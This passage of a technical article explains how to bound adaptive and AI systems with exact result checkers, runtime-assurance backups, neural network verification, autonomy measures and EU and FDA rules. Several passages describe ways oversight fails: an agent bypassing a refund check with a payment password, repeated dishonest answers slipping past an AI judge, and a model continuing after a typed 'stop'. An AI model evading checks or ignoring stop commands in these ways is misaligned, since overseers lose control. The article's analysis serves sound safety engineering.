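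They argue that every new arrangement that takes effect satisfies INV, because the checker must accept it first and accepts only arrangements that satisfy INV. Since this holds for any search program, the engineers can replace the program, even at runtime, without a new proof. A program that picked at random from the 162 arrangements would be just as safe, although it would need about 40 guesses on average.

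The method is most useful when answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 by hand is much quicker than finding those factors. Fischer and colleagues needed a few short procedures to check that agents in the factory use only the abilities they have. The correctness proof had five parts with an average of 25 steps each, and a theorem prover automated 77 per cent of it.

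The proof does not cover how long the search takes or whether it ever ends. Because the checker can only reject wrong arrangements, not find right ones, it can't by itself guarantee the "eventually" in the formula. The factory also has to pause while it reorganises. Fischer and colleagues proved the checker correct in a specification language before translating it into Java, so a mistake in the translation could undermine the guarantee. A faulty sensor could also undermine it, because if the sensor reports a broken drill as working, the checker will accept an arrangement that can't drill.

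### Conditions for an opaque model

The argument doesn't depend on how the search program works, so a language model could take its place. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. The shop's software carries out a refund only if the order exists, the money goes back to the card used for payment, and all refunds for the order total no more than its price. The software can check these conditions exactly from the shop's records, whatever led the model to propose the refund. The last condition limits the total because an agent might otherwise refund the same order twice, as simple retrying led to double payments in the tests described earlier.

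The guarantee holds only if every refund goes through this check. An agent that also has the password to the payment system can bypass the check.

Exact conditions often cover only part of what people want. Software can test whether a quotation appears word for word in its source, but not whether the quotation supports the claim. Nobody can yet state "helpful" or "honest" as a condition that a program can test exactly. Kantert and colleagues warned that in organic systems, the variables and conditions behind a corridor may be harder to assess for a whole application than its utility. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because its utility is also hard to assess.

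A second AI model could judge honesty, but it would make mistakes, and repeated attempts would make it more likely that a dishonest answer gets through. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of dishonest answers, and its errors are independent. If the first model submits 100 dishonest answers, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. An exact checker would reject all 100. Output filters also make mistakes, so they can make harmful answers rarer but can't guarantee that none gets through.

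The refund conditions also differ from those in the factory because an agent can meet them all without ever refunding anybody. In the factory, the robots must cover all three tasks, so an arrangement in which they do nothing is outside the corridor.

### A simple controller in reserve

The factory can leave its corridor for a while because unfinished workpieces can wait. A car or an aircraft may crash if it leaves its corridor, so the intervention has to come earlier.

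*GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for critical engineering work, describes the usual design for guaranteeing limits, the Simplex architecture, which goes back to work by Sha in 2001. A capable but unverified controller runs the system until it nears the limit of its safe range, when a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this kind of supervision, known as runtime assurance, as separating capability from authority. The backup can be much less capable than the learned controller because it only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety.

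Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the backup can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. Braking takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. If the backup needs half a second to take over, the car travels another 15 metres first. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup at least 90 metres before a stationary obstacle. An engineer can check this distance without knowing the learned controller's weights, but it is too short on a wet road, where the car brakes less sharply.

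Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother version on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their system uses a model of the aircraft to predict the path it would follow if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began immediately. The safety margin is the smallest margin along that path. The path must also end in a state where the backup can keep the aircraft safe from then on.

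Suppose the jet is diving through 1,500 metres towards a minimum altitude of 1,000 metres, and the predicted recovery has its lowest point at 1,080 metres. The margin is then 80 metres, although the jet is still 500 metres above the limit. As the margin shrinks, the system mixes more of the backup's command into the pilot's:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup

where λ rises from 0 to 1.

Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test scenarios in five flights. The aircraft always stayed within its limits on altitude, position and acceleration, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The pilot was human, so the flights did not test a learned controller. The calculation works the same way for any source of commands, but it depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

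A vehicle can also stay safe and still fail at its job. For example, a car might keep a safe distance from other cars but drive to the wrong city. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that safety checks on the vehicle alone did not keep its mission correct when it received faulty high-level commands. A small trial with a learned highway-driving policy led to the same conclusion.

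Runtime assurance is harder to apply to an AI agent that works on a computer, because the agent's safe range and the effects of its actions are harder to calculate. Stopping the agent isn't always a safe backup. If it has cancelled a customer's old insurance but not yet bought the new policy, stopping leaves the customer uninsured. The software could prevent this by blocking the cancellation until the new policy exists.

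A second copy of the same model would make a poor backup. *GURU* cites experience in nuclear power, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults that affect every identical copy. The established defence is to use components with different designs.

### How large a network can be verified

Another approach is to prove a property of the network itself. A typical claim is that an image classifier gives the right answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount. There are too many such images to test one by one, so a verifier calculates with ranges. If x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.5, then x₁ − x₂ is between 0.5 and 2. A unit that computes this difference therefore has a positive output for every input in those ranges.

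The calculated ranges can be much too wide. If two units both output x, and x is between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.5. The best tools track how units depend on each other and split the problem where the ranges are still too wide, but the number of pieces can double with every split.

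Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this has come. In the main track, the winning tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Weights | Changes to the input |
|---|---|---|
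| Large image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Up to 1/255 of the full range for each colour value |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 each | Anything within a box around known paraphrases |

The figure of 138 million is less impressive than it looks, because the competition had only 18 problems for that network, and some involved changing only one pixel. Transformers, such as language models, are harder to verify. The two in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Llama-3.3-70B has about 900,000 times as many weights as the larger of them. In September 2026, one of the competing teams published early work on verifying large GPT models, so this gap in size may narrow.

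The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot's work. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But the proof covers only the small classifier, not the much larger language model that first turns each sentence into numbers. The numbers for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box in which the proof holds.

Guarantees against larger changes come with lower accuracy. One image classifier, trained to make its robustness easier to prove, correctly classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered images. For 66.0 per cent of images, the winning tool could prove that the classifier's answer stayed right when each colour value changed by up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

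Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that none exists is much harder. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future tools to supply proofs that other programs can check, which would apply result checking to the verifiers. Such proofs would also make it easier to trust tools written by AI. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, and the results list no incorrect answers from it.

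### The degree of autonomy

Conditions and backups limit what a system can do. The degree of autonomy measures how the remaining decisions are divided between the system and people. Schmeck defines a static degree:

α = (V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>e</sub>) / V<sub>i</sub>

V<sub>i</sub> is the logarithm of the number of settings inside the system, and V<sub>e</sub> is the logarithm of the number of settings that people outside it can choose. With base-2 logarithms, both are in bits. Suppose a network of traffic lights has 2<sup>20</sup> internal settings, about a million, and its operators can choose among 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 overall goals. Then α = (20 − 5) / 20 = 0.75. α would be negative if people could choose among more settings than the system has inside.

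The static degree describes how much people could decide. A dynamic degree describes how much they do decide over a period:

β = ∫ (v<sub>i</sub>(t) − v<sub>e</sub>(t)) dt / ∫ v<sub>i</sub>(t) dt

Here v<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>e</sub> are the numbers of bits in the internal and external control actions at time t. Suppose that in one hour the traffic controller makes 60 decisions of 5 bits each and an operator makes six of the same size. Then β = (300 − 30) / 300 = 0.9. If the operator makes none in the next hour, β rises to 1, while α stays at 0.75 because the operator could still intervene. Schmeck's controlled self-organisation combines a low static degree with a high dynamic degree, so people can intervene a great deal but rarely do.

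Neither measure accounts for how important a decision is. An emergency stop is a single bit, so if it were the operators' only control over the traffic lights, α would be 0.95, even though they could shut down the whole network.

For an AI agent, the result also depends on what counts as a control action. Suppose an agent with fixed weights works for an hour and makes 200 tool calls, each a choice among 16 tools (4 bits). A person approves or rejects 20 of those calls (1 bit each). The agent writes 50,000 tokens in response to 300 tokens of instructions, and each token counts as b bits.

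| What counts as a control action | Inside | Outside | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Tool calls and approvals | 800 bits | 20 bits | 0.975 |
| Every token | 50,000b | 300b | 0.994 |

If the company retrained the model during that hour, the first row would also depend on whether the company's training software is part of the system. Tool calls are probably the most useful choice because they are how the agent affects the world outside the conversation, but β gives listing a folder the same weight as deleting it.

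### Why organic computing rejects full autonomy

When α is 1, people have no settings left to choose. Schmeck calls this undesirable because it makes outside control impossible. Tomforde and colleagues also reject the opposite extreme, in which people make every decision. They want a system to request help in some situations, for example when it has to balance several goals.

Requiring more approvals doesn't necessarily give people more control. If a person had to approve all 200 of the agent's tool calls, β would fall to 0.75, but the person would have only 18 seconds for each call. Approving every call without reading it would still count as 200 bits of control.

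The effect of a command also depends on how it reaches the system. If a user types "stop" into a chat, the model processes it as text and may carry on. But if the operator's software withdraws the agent's access to its tools, the agent can't make further tool calls, whatever the model writes. Withdrawing access is closer to ultimate control in the organic computing sense, and a tester can check that it works by doing it in the middle of a task.

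### Rules for systems that change after sale

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest rules for AI products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires that people can override such a system and stop it in a safe state. An agent that stops after cancelling one insurance policy but before buying the next might not be in a safe state.

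Article 15 of the Act requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a change in a learning system is exempt if the provider planned it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. The documentation must also describe the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

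Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies, so a good test result from before the launch is not enough.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the current text for their date.

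In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve planned changes to medical devices in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan, called a predetermined change control plan, together with its application for the device. The FDA asks for three parts:

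- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. The plan works somewhat like a corridor, and the tests somewhat like a result checker. But the tests estimate performance from a sample of cases, whereas Fischer and colleagues' checker tests an exact condition. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act requires a mathematical proof about the network.

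Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer use images from new scanners to retrain software that detects brain haemorrhages. The manufacturer can release a new version only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of haemorrhages it finds lies above 90 per cent. If the new version finds 925 out of 1,000, the interval runs from 90.9 to 94.1 per cent, and the manufacturer can release it. If it finds 910, the interval runs from 89.2 to 92.8 per cent, and the old version stays in use. Extending the software to detect tumours would be outside the plan and would need a new application, however well it did in the tests.
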